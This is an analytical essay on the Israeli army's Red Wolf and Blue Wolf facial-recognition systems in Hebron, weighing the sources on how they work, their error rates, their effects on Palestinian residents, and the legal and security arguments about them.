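# Red Wolf and Blue Wolf: facial recognition in Hebron as a precedent for AI-enabled population control

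## Why was facial recognition introduced in Hebron, and how does it identify a person?

The Israeli military reportedly uses two facial-recognition systems, Red Wolf and Blue Wolf, on Palestinians in Hebron, a city in the southern West Bank. Blue Wolf is a smartphone app that soldiers use to photograph a person's face and match it to a database. Red Wolf uses fixed cameras at checkpoints to identify people as they enter. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI), including the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *Nexus* (2024), cite Israeli surveillance of Palestinians as an early case of algorithmic control over a whole population.

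### The city and its movement rules

Israel captured Hebron in the 1967 war. In January 1997, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization agreed to split the city. The Palestinian Authority took over about 80 per cent, known as H1, and Israel kept the rest, known as H2, according to *The isolation of Palestinians in the Israeli-controlled area of Hebron city continues*, published in 2017 by OCHA, the United Nations' humanitarian coordination office. Under the *Hebron Protocol*, Palestinian police work in H1, while Israel holds "all powers and responsibilities for internal security and public order" in H2. The Israeli army stayed in H2 because Israeli settlers live there, in enclaves in and around the Old City.

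The agreement is still in force. In June 2026 Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, announced its annulment, but the Foreign Ministry contradicted him the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign Ministry denies claim of Hebron Agreement's cancellation*. The dispute was about planning and construction powers and did not change the security arrangements in H2.

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), the main published investigation of Red Wolf, puts the population of H2 at some 33,000 Palestinians and 850 settlers (800 elsewhere in the report). An OCHA map gives 33,749 Palestinians, of whom 1,022 live in a closed military area, 6,025 in a restricted area around it, and 26,702 outside both. OCHA's *Movement and Access in the West Bank* (2026), which has the newest count, again gives about 7,000 Palestinians, and several hundred settlers, for the part of H2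 under strict movement rules. Soldiers staff 89 checkpoints in the West Bank around the clock, and 34 of them are in H2.

Orders and permits governed movement in Hebron long before facial recognition. The Civil Administration, a body under Israel's Defence Ministry, issues more than 100 types of permit to Palestinians in the occupied territories. Settlers, other Israelis and foreigners generally need none. Within H2, the army closed main streets to Palestinian cars and some streets to Palestinian pedestrians. *Life in Hebron City Center* (2018), by the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, describes the arrangement as openly based on a "principle of separation". According to OCHA, its purpose is to protect the settlers from Palestinian violence and let them lead a normal life.

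The rules tightened in late 2015, during a wave of stabbings and alleged stabbings in which one Israeli and 25 Palestinians suspected of attacks died in the city. On 1 November the army declared the Tel Rumeida neighbourhood and Shuhada Street a closed military zone. It registered the Palestinian residents and gave each a number, handwritten on the cover of their identity card. The only Palestinians soldiers then admitted were those with a number and children under 16, who carry no card. The army also rebuilt Checkpoint 56, the main way in from H1, with automated turnstiles, metal detectors and a lookout post. The closure order apparently lapsed in May 2016, but the restrictions continued in practice, as OCHA's *Dignity denied* noted in 2020. From May 2019 the army said it would let visitors in, but it did so inconsistently.

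The handwritten number allowed a soldier to check the person at the turnstile against a list of people who may pass. Red Wolf reportedly does the same check faster. The list has become more important since October 2023. According to OCHA, Israel has since then admitted only registered Palestinian residents to the restricted part of H2, through three main checkpoints that open at 07:00 and generally close at 20:00.

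Facial recognition in Hebron adds to a system that can also work by force, and some orders don't require a list. In January 2026, the army put about 25,000 H2 residents under curfew for an operation that it said targeted militant infrastructure and illegal weapons. It enforced the curfew with armoured vehicles, rooftop snipers and earth mounds across the roads, according to OCHA's *Humanitarian Situation Update #354* (2026).

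### Biometric control before Blue Wolf

Israel began identifying Palestinians by biometrics, or measurements of the body, in 1999. The anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend writes in *Algorithmic State Violence* (2023) that biometric identity cards were meant to speed labourers through the Erez crossing between Gaza and Israel, and that by 2004 every Palestinian worker in the West Bank and Gaza held one. Amnesty International calls the system that controlled the workers' passage, first in Gaza and later in the West Bank, Basel.

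Amnesty lists a system called Maoz, from 2004, as the next step. This is a little misleading, because Maoz is part of the history of Israeli biometrics but only loosely connected to Hebron. It was a database of foreign workers that Israel set up without a legal framework to deport illegal workers faster and keep them from returning.

The army introduced facial recognition at the crossings into Israel, where it announced kiosks in 2019 that scan a Palestinian's identity card and face, check for an entry permit and keep track of who enters. The kiosks run on software from the Israeli start-up AnyVision. The Washington Post, which described Blue Wolf in 2021, compared them to the kiosks at American airports. Although the army introduced the kiosks publicly, a former soldier and four Hebron residents told the newspaper that nobody had notified the population about the face-scanning cameras in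 Hebron.

NBC and the Israeli business paper TheMarker reported that AnyVision was helping the army build a wider network of face-scanning cameras across the West Bank. Amnesty could not establish with certainty which companies supply the facial recognition in Hebron, so it is unknown whether AnyVision's software runs there.

The Hebron network is called Hebron Smart City. In a 2020 article on its website, the army called it a "major milestone" and described cameras and radars throughout the city that detect movement and unfamiliar noise. The army adapted parts of the system that it had first used around Gaza. One resident near the Cave of the Patriarchs, a site holy to Jews and Muslims, told the Post that cameras stood about every 300 feet in his quarter, some of them on the roofs of homes. Amnesty's researchers counted at least 24 surveillance devices at Checkpoint 56 alone.

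The date when the checkpoint cameras began to recognise faces is less certain. Amnesty cites an OCHA article, *Dignity denied*, for the finding that six H2 checkpoints had facial recognition by 2019. The article mentions six fortified checkpoints, but it lists towers, turnstiles, revolving doors and metal detectors, and no facial recognition. Amnesty has better support from B'Tselem, which it credits with reporting the technology at checkpoints around H2 in September 2019. That fits *Automating occupation* (2021), a law-journal article which says the public first learned of Israeli facial recognition in the occupied territory through media investigations in 2019.

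### Why the army wanted it

The Israeli army told The Washington Post that "routine security operations" served both the fight against terrorism and Palestinians' quality of life, but it declined to discuss its capabilities. On its website, it argued that Hebron's smart city system lets soldiers identify people and respond to incidents faster and at lower cost.

Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned the route of Israel's separation barrier, gave Goodfriend a fuller account in 2022. During and after the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, the army watched men who fitted a profile. "We thought every young guy from seventeen to twenty-five could be a terrorist," Tirza said, especially if he was single and came from a refugee camp. Soldiers strip-searched such men at checkpoints and questioned them in the street. Then people outside the profile carried out attacks.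 Tirza said biometrics were the way "to find the right people, and leave everyone else alone". Israeli officials call the aim a "frictionless" occupation, with shorter queues and fewer soldiers on the ground.

Tirza has a commercial interest, since his company markets body cameras with facial recognition to police forces and armies. Still, his account is plausible as a description of what planners hoped for, and attacks by people who fit no profile were a real problem for the army. But a researcher at Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli army veterans who oppose the occupation, told Amnesty International that the smart city serves to let Palestinians "know that they are always being watched". Amnesty concludes that genuine security needs are not the driving force, a judgement about intent that it bases on the wider pattern of restrictions and not on any internal document about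 the cameras. How the technology works is a more direct test of Tirza's claim.

### How software recognises a face

The software first finds the face in a photograph and usually turns and scales it to a standard position. A neural network, a program trained on many pictures of faces, then converts the image into a list of numbers called a template, often several hundred numbers long. No single number stands for a feature such as the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person, even if they were taken in different light or some years apart, and dissimilar lists for two different people.

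To compare two faces, the software compares the two lists. A common measure treats each list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score s is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Real photographs of the same person score somewhere in between, so the operator has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a match. If the threshold is high, the software misses people it should recognise, and if it is low, the software matches different people. Better software reduces both errors, but someone still has to decide which matters more.

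In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the software checks it with a single comparison, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. A kiosk that reads an identity card can work this way, because the card supplies the name. In one-to-many identification, the software starts without a claimed identity and compares the face with every template in the database to find out who the person is. Amnesty says the Hebron systems use one-to-many identification, and residents told its researchers that soldiers at the checkpoint knew who they were before they had shown a card.

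The difference matters because errors add up over a database. Take an invented figure, purely for illustration: a false match rate of one in a million per comparison. A one-to-one check then goes wrong once in a million attempts with an impostor. A search through N faces produces on average N × 0.000001 false matches:

| Faces in the database | Average false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
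|---|---|---|
| 33,000 (roughly the Palestinians of H2) | 0.033 | about 3% |
| 3,000,000 (nearly the Palestinians of the West Bank) | 3 | about 95% |

The software is identical in both rows. With the smaller database about one search in 30 turns up a stranger, and with the larger one nearly every search does. (The last column assumes that the comparisons are independent of one another. They are not quite, since a database of a whole population contains brothers, sisters and cousins who look alike.)

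A false match does not always do harm. If the person at the camera is in the database, their own record will usually score higher than the false match, and software that returns only the best match will then identify them correctly. The danger is greatest for someone who is missing from the database or whose stored photograph is poor, because the best match may then be someone else's record, with that person's security rating.

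Tirza promised to leave everyone else alone, but a checkpoint that admits only registered residents has to recognise them, so all of them must be enrolled. If the army only wanted to find suspects, it could load a few hundred suspects' faces into the system and let everybody else pass unidentified. Wolf Pack, the reported database behind the Hebron systems, holds profiles of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank. That is well beyond what finding "the right people" requires, but it is what one would expect of a system designed to administer permission to move.

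### How accurate the technology is

The standard public measurements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests developers' algorithms on its own photo collections. NIST (2020) distinguishes two error rates for one-to-many searches. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for a person in the database that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for a person not in the database that return somebody.

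The best algorithms now do very well on both. In NIST's report of 27 August 2025, an algorithm from the American company ROC searched 1.6 million faces using photographs from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that it failed to put the right person first in "just below 0.001 percent" of cases. The trade publication probably misread a fraction as a percentage, since 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, fits the neighbouring results much better. In July 2024, for instance, the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 0.15 per cent while holding false positives to one search in a thousand, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor describing its own results in NIST's latest round, says it came first in a search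 of 12 million identities and cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 per cent from its 2025 entry.

Compared with these results, the invented rate in the table is far too pessimistic for a leading product. To limit false positives to one in a thousand searches of 3 million faces, an algorithm needs a false match rate of about one in three billion per comparison. Commercial software can therefore search a database the size of the West Bank's population, if the photographs are good.

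No accuracy figures for Blue Wolf or Red Wolf appear to be public, and the army did not respond to the Post's questions about concerns over facial recognition. If both use the same software, Blue Wolf probably makes more mistakes than Red Wolf because its pictures are taken in worse conditions. Soldiers take them on patrol and, by one veteran's account, used an old army-issue smartphone on people who sometimes resisted. At a Red Wolf checkpoint, the person stands still in a confined space, facing the cameras, in conditions close to those of the border photographs in NIST's tests.

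In 2019, NIST found that most of the remaining errors, even with good portraits, came from ageing, injury and poor image quality. For at least 5 per cent of images, the correct record often ranked first but scored too low to be distinguished from a false match, so a person had to decide. That share has probably fallen as algorithms have improved. In Hebron, the person who decides is a soldier at a checkpoint screen or on patrol with a phone.

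## How do Blue Wolf and Red Wolf work, and how good is the evidence?

A soldier in the West Bank who has no Blue Wolf phone must call the company's operations room to find out whether a Palestinian may pass. The operations room asks the brigade, which asks the local office of the Civil Administration. A lieutenant who served in the Civil Administration in 2021 told Breaking the Silence, the veterans' organisation, that this took twenty minutes to half an hour. The Palestinian had to wait, sometimes at gunpoint. The lieutenant saw this happen at Gush Etzion Junction, north of Hebron, where there had been three attempted stabbings in three months. A platoon commander who had no Blue Wolf phone aimed a weapon at a man who was walking from a supermarket to get a lift, and held him there until approval came.

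Amnesty International describes a shorter chain, in which the soldier calls a "war room" and an operator looks the person up in Wolf Pack. A former soldier who knew Wolf Pack said it runs only on desktop computers in secure offices, so a patrol could not consult it directly. Its profiles contain photographs, family histories, education and a security rating. A Breaking the Silence employee told Amnesty that the profiles also include addresses and whatever else the Civil Administration collects. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, shares control of the information and has a say in whom the army arrests.

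### Blue Wolf on patrol

Blue Wolf is an app on a soldier's phone. If a man carries a smartcard with a barcode, the soldier scans it. If he has only an identity card, the soldier photographs his face and the app looks for a match. When it finds one, the screen flashes green for "let him pass", yellow for "detain him" or red for "arrest him immediately". Five soldiers described the colours, and The Washington Post obtained a screenshot of the system.

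Accounts differ on what else the soldier learns. The lieutenant said the phone shows only whether the person has permits or restrictions ("that's it"), not the reason for a restriction. The database behind it seems to hold more. Haaretz's *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names*, from March 2022, lists age, address, vehicle number plates and contacts with other people. An activist in Hebron told Amnesty that soldiers' behaviour changes after a scan "because they see all the information". The lieutenant worked with the permit systems and is the better witness to what is on the screen. The activist could only watch the soldier's reaction, and a yellow or red screen alone could explain that reaction.

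Blue Wolf can only recognise people whom somebody has enrolled. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that a patrol went out with an order to "collect ten faces". A soldier greeted a passer-by, asked for an identity card, typed its number into the app, and photographed first the card and then the face. The number links the picture of the face to a record that the authorities already have, so the face alone can later bring up that record.

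The sergeant photographed young men but not the shopkeeper or the old woman outside her house. With women, the patrol photographed only the card. Nobody refused, since "they can't say no". But a soldier from another patrol told the Post that children tended to pose while older women often resisted, and that forcing them was traumatic for him. Units evidently had no common rule about whom to photograph.

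The order for ten faces was small compared with the quota one soldier described to the Post, which required his unit to take at least 1,500 photographs a week. Two soldiers who served in Hebron in 2020 said that the app ranked units by the number of faces they had captured, and that the winners got prizes such as a night off. The high score appears to have been above 1,000 a week. At 1,500 a week, a unit would take as many pictures in 22 weeks as H2 has Palestinian residents, though it would surely photograph many people more than once.

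The Post reported in November 2021 that the push had slowed. But four months later, soldiers told Haaretz that they had a new quota of 50 Palestinians per shift at a checkpoint or guard post, and could not go off duty until they met it. They said the order came from a competition within Central Command, the army's West Bank headquarters. Goodfriend likewise writes that soldiers were adding scores of civilians every day in spring 2022. Soldiers with a quota to meet have reason to hurry, and hurried pictures make poor records to match against later.

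Some soldiers took photographs during raids on homes. On 3 September 2021, B'Tselem filmed soldiers in Hebron lining up a family, including children, to photograph them. By then, the head of Central Command had ordered an end to such "mapping" of households not suspected of anything. Amnesty writes that soldiers can use Blue Wolf in these raids, but it does not establish that the photographs from this raid went into the app.

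The sergeant told the patrol's soldiers that enrolment would make life easier for Palestinians at checkpoints, and later called this one of the "lies" that a commander has to sell. The sergeant thought the army wanted people in its system "for control". Before going out to arrest someone, the unit typed his number into Blue Wolf to see what he looked like.

Settlement guards have their own app, White Wolf. Civilian security coordinators, settlers whom the Defence Ministry appoints to guard a settlement, use it to check the identity cards of Palestinian labourers at the gate. According to the lieutenant, border police at the crossings use it too. The app shows whether a person has a work permit and whether the Shin Bet, the police or the army has imposed a restriction. The guards are not allowed to detain anyone. None of the accounts mentions face scanning, so White Wolf seems to be a card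 reader.

### Red Wolf at the checkpoint

The fullest account of Red Wolf comes from a commander who operated it in Hebron and gave testimony to Breaking the Silence, which published it. About ten cameras photograph everyone who comes through the checkpoint, and the resident's face appears on the soldier's computer. If the software matches the face to a record, the screen can turn green before the soldier has seen any document. If it doesn't, the soldier asks for the resident's identity card and types in the number, and the screen then shows a colour. Facial recognition is therefore a shortcut for an identity-card check, and it works best for people who pass often.

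The colours are those of Blue Wolf, but yellow has a different meaning:

| Colour | Blue Wolf | Red Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Let the person pass | Do a security check, then open the turnstile |
| Yellow | Detain | Not identified: call the division or the Civil Administration's local office |
| Red | Arrest immediately | Wanted: lock the turnstile and call for an arrest |

The cameras take pictures automatically, but a soldier has to enter the person's identity. The commander could open a stored photograph after the person had left and add the identity number, which soldiers called making "matches". This was a competition too, and the battalion counted who had added the most new names.

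This work is probably enrolment, which adds people to the list the system can name. Amnesty describes it as training the facial-recognition algorithm so that it can eventually recognise unknown faces without human help, which is probably a misunderstanding. The commander also talked of "teaching" the system but, when asked, said this meant matching a person's identity to the photos. That list can grow while the neural network that turns faces into templates stays as the manufacturer delivered it. Software cannot work out a person's identity number from his face unless someone has already linked the two, however long soldiers train it.

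### Who decides?

Amnesty has given three versions of what happens to a person whom Red Wolf does not recognise. Its report says the system "may deny them entry", its press release says they "will be denied passage" (Amnesty International, 2023), and one of its researchers told Democracy Now! that they "might be held back" while a soldier matches their card to the picture. The report also says that decisions about passage could be automatic. Amnesty bases this on five people who suspected that facial recognition governed the checkpoint.

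The commander's testimony supports the mildest version. Even after a green result, the turnstile stays shut until the soldier presses a button. The commander said that a red result "never happened", because wanted men know of ways around the checkpoint, and blamed yellow results on "a computer bug". The people the commander did turn back had no identity card. Amnesty quotes this testimony at length in its description of Red Wolf but leaves out these answers. They matter because they are the only published account by an operator of what the system did from day to day.

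These observations cover only one soldier's shifts. Eyad, a resident of H2, told Amnesty that soldiers at times appeared to rely on facial recognition to keep certain residents from returning home. He could see soldiers turning people away, but not what was on their screen.

On this evidence, a soldier always opens the gate, and nothing shows that the software has barred anyone by itself. But the soldier probably decides little. A green screen gives no reason to refuse, a red one comes with a fixed procedure, and a yellow one requires the soldier to call someone else. In most cases, an official in the Shin Bet, the police or the army had already made the real decision by putting a restriction on the person's record, and Red Wolf relays it to the soldier at the turnstile.

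### How far the sources are independent

The Post's article relies on six anonymous former soldiers. All six had given accounts to Breaking the Silence, and the newspaper interviewed two of them itself. Its reporter also went to Hebron and talked to residents. Five soldiers and a screenshot support the colours, but the description of Wolf Pack, the target of 1,500 photographs and the claim that checkpoint cameras can match a car to its owner each come from one person.

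Amnesty interviewed seven Hebron residents and 14 East Jerusalem residents in May and June 2022. Its researchers saw the cameras at Checkpoint 56, but they surveyed Hebron less thoroughly than Jerusalem because of concern for their safety. Amnesty also verified 39 videos, including 15 from East Jerusalem that showed detentions in which surveillance technology was apparently used. None of the videos showing this came from Hebron. Amnesty relied on the commander for its description of how Red Wolf works, and two other soldiers independently corroborated the commander's account. All three had testified to Breaking the Silence.

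So both investigations, and much of the later coverage, lead back to Breaking the Silence. An AFP story, published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Israel Using Facial Recognition Surveillance in Palestinian City*, quotes the group's advocacy director. In May 2023 the New Israel Fund, which gives the group grants, published an interview with a reservist who had operated Red Wolf. It matches the commander's testimony almost answer for answer and is surely the same interview in another translation, so it does not count as a second witness.

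Breaking the Silence opposes the occupation, and soldiers who regret their service are more likely to come forward than those who don't. The group says that more than 1,400 soldiers have testified and that it checks all facts against other eyewitnesses or the archives of human rights organisations. A better reason to trust these testimonies is that they include much that doesn't help the group's campaign. An organisation that doctored its material would be unlikely to keep the accounts of a checkpoint commander who never saw a red light and a sergeant whom nobody refused.

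The Haaretz report is the best independent support for Blue Wolf. Its soldiers spoke to the newspaper directly while they were still serving, and they had already protested to their commanders. One objected on military grounds, complaining that the quota took soldiers away from guarding the public. Red Wolf has no comparable confirmation from soldiers outside Breaking the Silence, but there are accounts from residents. Two told Amnesty that they had passed without showing a card, and others had told the Post's reporter much the same in 2021.

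### What the army has said

The army has never denied that the systems exist. It acknowledged White Wolf in a right-wing Israeli publication in 2019. In June 2021 it published an online brochure inviting recruits to join a new platoon that "will turn you into a Blue Wolf", with smart cameras and sensors that detect "the movement of wanted people". In December 2021 the Israeli news site Ynet reported on an instructional video for soldiers, under a headline about how to identify suspects "and win prizes". Amnesty cites the video as the army's acknowledgement of the Blue Wolf app. If the headline is accurate, the army's own video also supports the soldiers' accounts of the competition.

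The army's spokespeople declined to discuss its capabilities with Haaretz in 2022, as they had with the Post. In 2023, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*, the army told The New York Times that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations" while trying to minimise harm to Palestinians' routine. It again declined to discuss capabilities when asked specifically about facial recognition.

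Amnesty decided at the outset not to engage with Israeli officials because it feared leaks and risks to its researchers. It wrote to the state on 19 April 2023, about two weeks before publication, and had no answer when the report came out. The precaution is understandable, but two weeks gives a government little time to answer a report of this size. More time would probably not have helped, given how the army treated the newspapers' questions.

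### When Red Wolf began, and what it is connected to

The army almost certainly began using Red Wolf before 2022. Amnesty says witnesses encountered the "new" system that year, and The Times of Israel accordingly reported that the army had used it since then, but Amnesty's own footnote dates the commander's testimony to 2020. However, Amnesty's chapter on methods mentions a commander and two officers who served in early 2022, apparently the same three soldiers. The sergeant who collected faces in Hebron in 2020 already compared Blue Wolf with Red Wolf. In WNYC Studios' *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology*, the Post's reporter, Elizabeth Dwoskin, recalled Hebron residents telling her in 2021 that for the previous six or seven months, soldiers had recognised them before they handed over a card. Most likely, Red Wolf was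 running by 2020 and residents noticed it gradually, as soldiers matched more faces to numbers.

Amnesty's report has other minor errors. It quotes the same activist twice on when soldiers got face-scanning phones, once with the year 2021 and once with 2022, and a footnote still contains an editor's request for newer settler numbers. These errors don't undermine the main findings, but they are a good reason to read the testimonies themselves.

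Amnesty sees a "high likelihood" that Red Wolf is connected to Wolf Pack and the Blue Wolf pictures, because all three provide similar information. A sergeant's testimony is stronger evidence that the systems share data. The sergeant said Blue Wolf sometimes had no photograph of a man the unit was about to arrest, because he had not gone through any checkpoints or passed any cameras. That explanation only makes sense if pictures from checkpoints normally reach Blue Wolf. Red Wolf must also draw on some official register, or it could not return a colour for an identity number, but it is unproven whether that register is Wolf Pack.

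### The AnyVision audit

One formal inquiry seems at first to contradict all this. After the reports in 2019 that AnyVision's software was watching Palestinians across the West Bank, the law firm Covington & Burling audited the company, in which Microsoft had invested. Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, led the work. M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020), which Microsoft's venture fund published on 27 March 2020, gives the result: on the available evidence, AnyVision's software was not running a programme of mass surveillance in the West Bank and never had. The auditors did confirm that the software was in use at crossings between Israel and the West Bank, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision* records. Microsoft sold its stake anyway. (The Post dates Microsoft's withdrawal to the fighting in Gaza in May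 2021, more than a year after the joint statement announced it.)

The audit covered only AnyVision, up to March 2020. It could not consider the soldiers' accounts of Blue Wolf, which The Washington Post published twenty months later, and it did not cover other companies' software. One other candidate was TSG, a security company in Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post, TSG said in 2018 that it supplied Israeli security forces with software for identifying vehicles and had added facial recognition to it. The audit is therefore a fair reason not to name AnyVision as the maker of the Hebron systems, but it is not evidence that the systems don't exist.

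### Are the systems still in use?

Published first-hand accounts of Blue Wolf and Red Wolf seem to stop in early 2023, when the Hebron activist last spoke to Amnesty. The army's wider use of facial recognition continued. *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, in Hürriyet Daily News, says the army uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians, according to leaked documents that the Guardian reported in November 2026. The cameras at Checkpoint 56 probably still recognise people, since the restricted part of H2 still admits only registered residents and there is no report that the army has withdrawn either system. But the upload doesn't show that they do, and no soldier or resident has publicly confirmed it since the war in Gaza began.

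## What have the systems changed for residents and for security?

Goodfriend's study, the closest published look at daily life under Hebron's cameras, draws on 24 months of fieldwork in Tel Aviv, Jerusalem, Hebron and Ramallah in 2021 and 2022. It quotes three Hebron residents: the activist Issa Amro, who co-founded Youth Against Settlements, and two women she calls Samira and Amahl. Amro, who had just helped Breaking the Silence and The Washington Post expose Blue Wolf, introduced Goodfriend to Samira. Three people, at least two of them from one circle, can show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are in H2. The study's strength is that the women also described life before the cameras, so readers can try to tell what has changed.

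### Cameras at home

The army put cameras on Samira's roof in early 2021. Soldiers can reach them only by entering her front door and climbing the stairs from her living room. They come without warning to restart the cameras after a power cut or repair them after bad weather. Once, when nobody was home, they broke the door off its hinge. Samira now keeps her headscarf on when she is alone and is reluctant to go out in case they come. She told Goodfriend that soldiers had also come in before the cameras were installed, "but only every so often."

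Amahl lives a few hundred metres away. Soldiers cut down the oak that screened her patio and put up a post with a camera pointing at her front door. Her son hung a tarpaulin to block the view, and the army removed it the next day. She feels watched even in her bedroom, partly because of rumours that the army can see through walls.

None of this requires facial recognition, since an ordinary security camera on the same roof would need the same repairs and overlook the same patio. Goodfriend attributes these effects to Blue Wolf, but Blue Wolf is a phone app, and she is describing the wider camera network. The rumours are slightly different, because residents who don't know what a camera can do have reason to assume the worst, and the army refuses to discuss its capabilities.

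The same applies to much of what residents told The Washington Post in 2021. Yaser Abu Markhyah, a father of four, no longer let his children play in front of the house, and relatives from neighbourhoods with less surveillance avoided visiting. When his six-year-old daughter dropped a teaspoon from the roof, soldiers soon arrived and accused him of throwing stones, a response that would require only a camera with a motion detector.

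Amro showed the newspaper empty houses on his street and said that restrictions and surveillance had driven the families out. Surveillance may have added to the pressure, but many homes were empty more than a decade before the first reports of facial recognition in the city centre. B'Tselem's survey there in late 2006 found 1,014 vacant Palestinian homes, about 42 per cent of the total. Samira and Amahl both called their situation unbearable, but neither said that the cameras would make her leave.

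### Stops, checks and refusals

Facial recognition has a more direct effect in the street, because soldiers have to photograph residents to build the database. When soldiers had a quota of photographs, they stopped people they had no reason to suspect, including children on their way home from school. Those stops would not have happened without the database. Amro told Goodfriend that soldiers held minors for hours for refusing to be photographed. These stops are the clearest harm caused by the technology itself, and they contradict officials' promise of a "frictionless" occupation.

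Amro also described a thirteen-year-old girl whom soldiers detained for five hours after Blue Wolf identified her as a threat on her way home from school. The account is second-hand and doesn't establish what went wrong. The software may have matched her to a stranger, her own record may have carried a wrong rating, or the soldiers may have misread the screen. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Israel Uploaded 3.5M Photos of Palestinians to Amazon Facial Recognition Tech*, cites a New York Times report that Israel's facial recognition in Gaza at times flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. But the Gaza programme operated in wartime, and its errors are weak evidence of how often Blue Wolf fails.

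Facial recognition can help people whom soldiers would have stopped anyway, because a Blue Wolf phone replaces a slow call to the operations room with an almost instant answer. If a check now takes one minute instead of 25, soldiers would have to make more than 25 times as many checks before Palestinians lost more time in total. Lost time is not the only harm, however, and a fast check doesn't benefit someone whom soldiers would not otherwise have stopped. Nobody seems to have published waiting times for Hebron's checkpoints before and after Red Wolf, so the amount of time saved there is unknown.

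A resident told Amnesty that soldiers used facial recognition to keep people from returning home. Soldiers have had the power to keep residents out since the army registered them in 2015. Red Wolf could make this worse if soldiers turned away people with valid cards because the system did not recognise their faces, but the commander who operated it reported no such cases.

The information on the screen isn't new either. The activist who noticed soldiers' behaviour change after a scan would have seen a similar change after a call to the operations room. But calls are slow, so soldiers have a reason to save them for people they suspect, whereas they can scan anyone. "There is no influence we can have on the system," the activist told Amnesty International. Palestinians complained of secret security restrictions on their permits long before Blue Wolf, and the app now makes those restrictions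 part of every street patrol.

The evidence that facial recognition affects activists is stronger in East Jerusalem than in Hebron. Police in East Jerusalem use a camera network called Mabat 2000, which Amnesty says enables them to identify protesters. Soldiers in Hebron have little need for software to recognise the activist Amro, whom they had arrested many times before 2020. Facial recognition is a bigger threat to people who attend one demonstration and hope to remain anonymous.

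### Amnesty's legal argument

Amnesty makes two independent legal arguments. One concerns apartheid, defined as inhuman acts committed to establish and maintain one racial group's domination and systematic oppression of another. Amnesty concluded in a 2022 report that Israel's treatment of Palestinians meets this definition. *Automated Apartheid* adds that facial recognition helps to maintain this system of apartheid. Palestinians are the only residents of H2 who must use the checkpoints, and the databases contain only Palestinians. Because the checkpoints control access to work, schools, hospitals and relatives, restricting movement also restricts most other rights. Amnesty also argues that surveillance is part of a "coercive environment" that pushes Palestinians out of areas Israel wants.

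"Automated" therefore describes how the authorities enforce the rules, and Amnesty does not claim that software created the segregation. A reader who rejects Amnesty's 2022 conclusion has no reason to accept the 2023 report's title.

The privacy argument does not depend on the conflict. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Human rights bodies require any interference to be authorised by a clear and public law, to serve a legitimate aim such as public order, and to be necessary and proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would work and the harm does not outweigh the benefit. One-to-many identification collects and compares the faces of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Amnesty classes this as indiscriminate mass surveillance, which it says can never be proportionate, in Hebron or anywhere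 else. Its report does not cover one-to-one checks, such as those at airports.

The claim that facial recognition can never be proportionate is hard to reconcile with a test of harm against benefit. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully because the rules left officers too much discretion, but it did not find the use disproportionate. The police had compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of a few hundred people and deleted those that didn't match. Governments that want to use the technology can cite such cases.

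Hebron would probably fail the test even without Amnesty's absolute rule. The army keeps records of virtually everyone and appears to have published no law governing whom soldiers may photograph or how long they may keep the pictures. A milder measure is also available if the purpose is to admit registered residents. A turnstile can read the identity card and compare the face with that one record, which would also catch someone using a borrowed card. One-to-many search offers only modest further benefits to justify a face database of a whole population. It spares residents the trouble of taking out the card, and it can identify people who have no card or carry a forged one.

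### Israel's answer

Israel rejects the apartheid charge, and its Foreign Ministry called Amnesty's 2022 report false and antisemitic. In Israel's view, the different rules in the West Bank stem from citizenship and an unresolved national conflict, not race. Arab citizens of Israel vote, sit in parliament and have served on the Supreme Court. Foreigners may walk down Hebron streets that are closed to Palestinians, which suggests the streets are not reserved for one race. The international convention against racial discrimination also exempts distinctions between citizens and non-citizens. Palestinian leaders signed the agreement that gave Israel responsibility for security in H2.

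The security case for the systems rests on Hebron's long record of attacks, which would make any army in charge there want to know who is approaching its soldiers. Rioters killed 67 Jews in the city in 1929 and ended a centuries-old community. Palestinian gunmen killed six Jews outside a settlers' building in 1980, a sniper shot dead a ten-month-old girl in 2001, and an ambush in 2002 killed twelve soldiers and guards on the road to the Cave of the Patriarchs. More attacks followed in the stabbings of 2015. Settlers have killed too. In 1994 Baruch Goldstein shot dead 29 Palestinians at prayer in the Cave, and the army responded with new restrictions on Palestinians.

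The law of occupation gives this some support. The Fourth Geneva Convention permits control and security measures made necessary by war, and the Hague Regulations oblige an occupier to maintain public order. Israel denies that the Convention formally applies, because it regards the territory as disputed rather than occupied, but says it voluntarily observes the humanitarian provisions. If some control is unavoidable, a camera that identifies a resident in a second may be the mildest form of it. Tirza told Goodfriend that the aim was to "minimize humiliation". A soldier who knows that a man has a clean record also has less reason to point a rifle at him, which could save Palestinian lives.

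This is a serious argument for checking identities, but a weaker one for the rules that the checks enforce. A state usually has the right to treat its citizens differently from foreigners on its own territory. But Hebron is outside Israel, the Palestinians there are at home, and the Israeli citizens who can move more freely are settlers.

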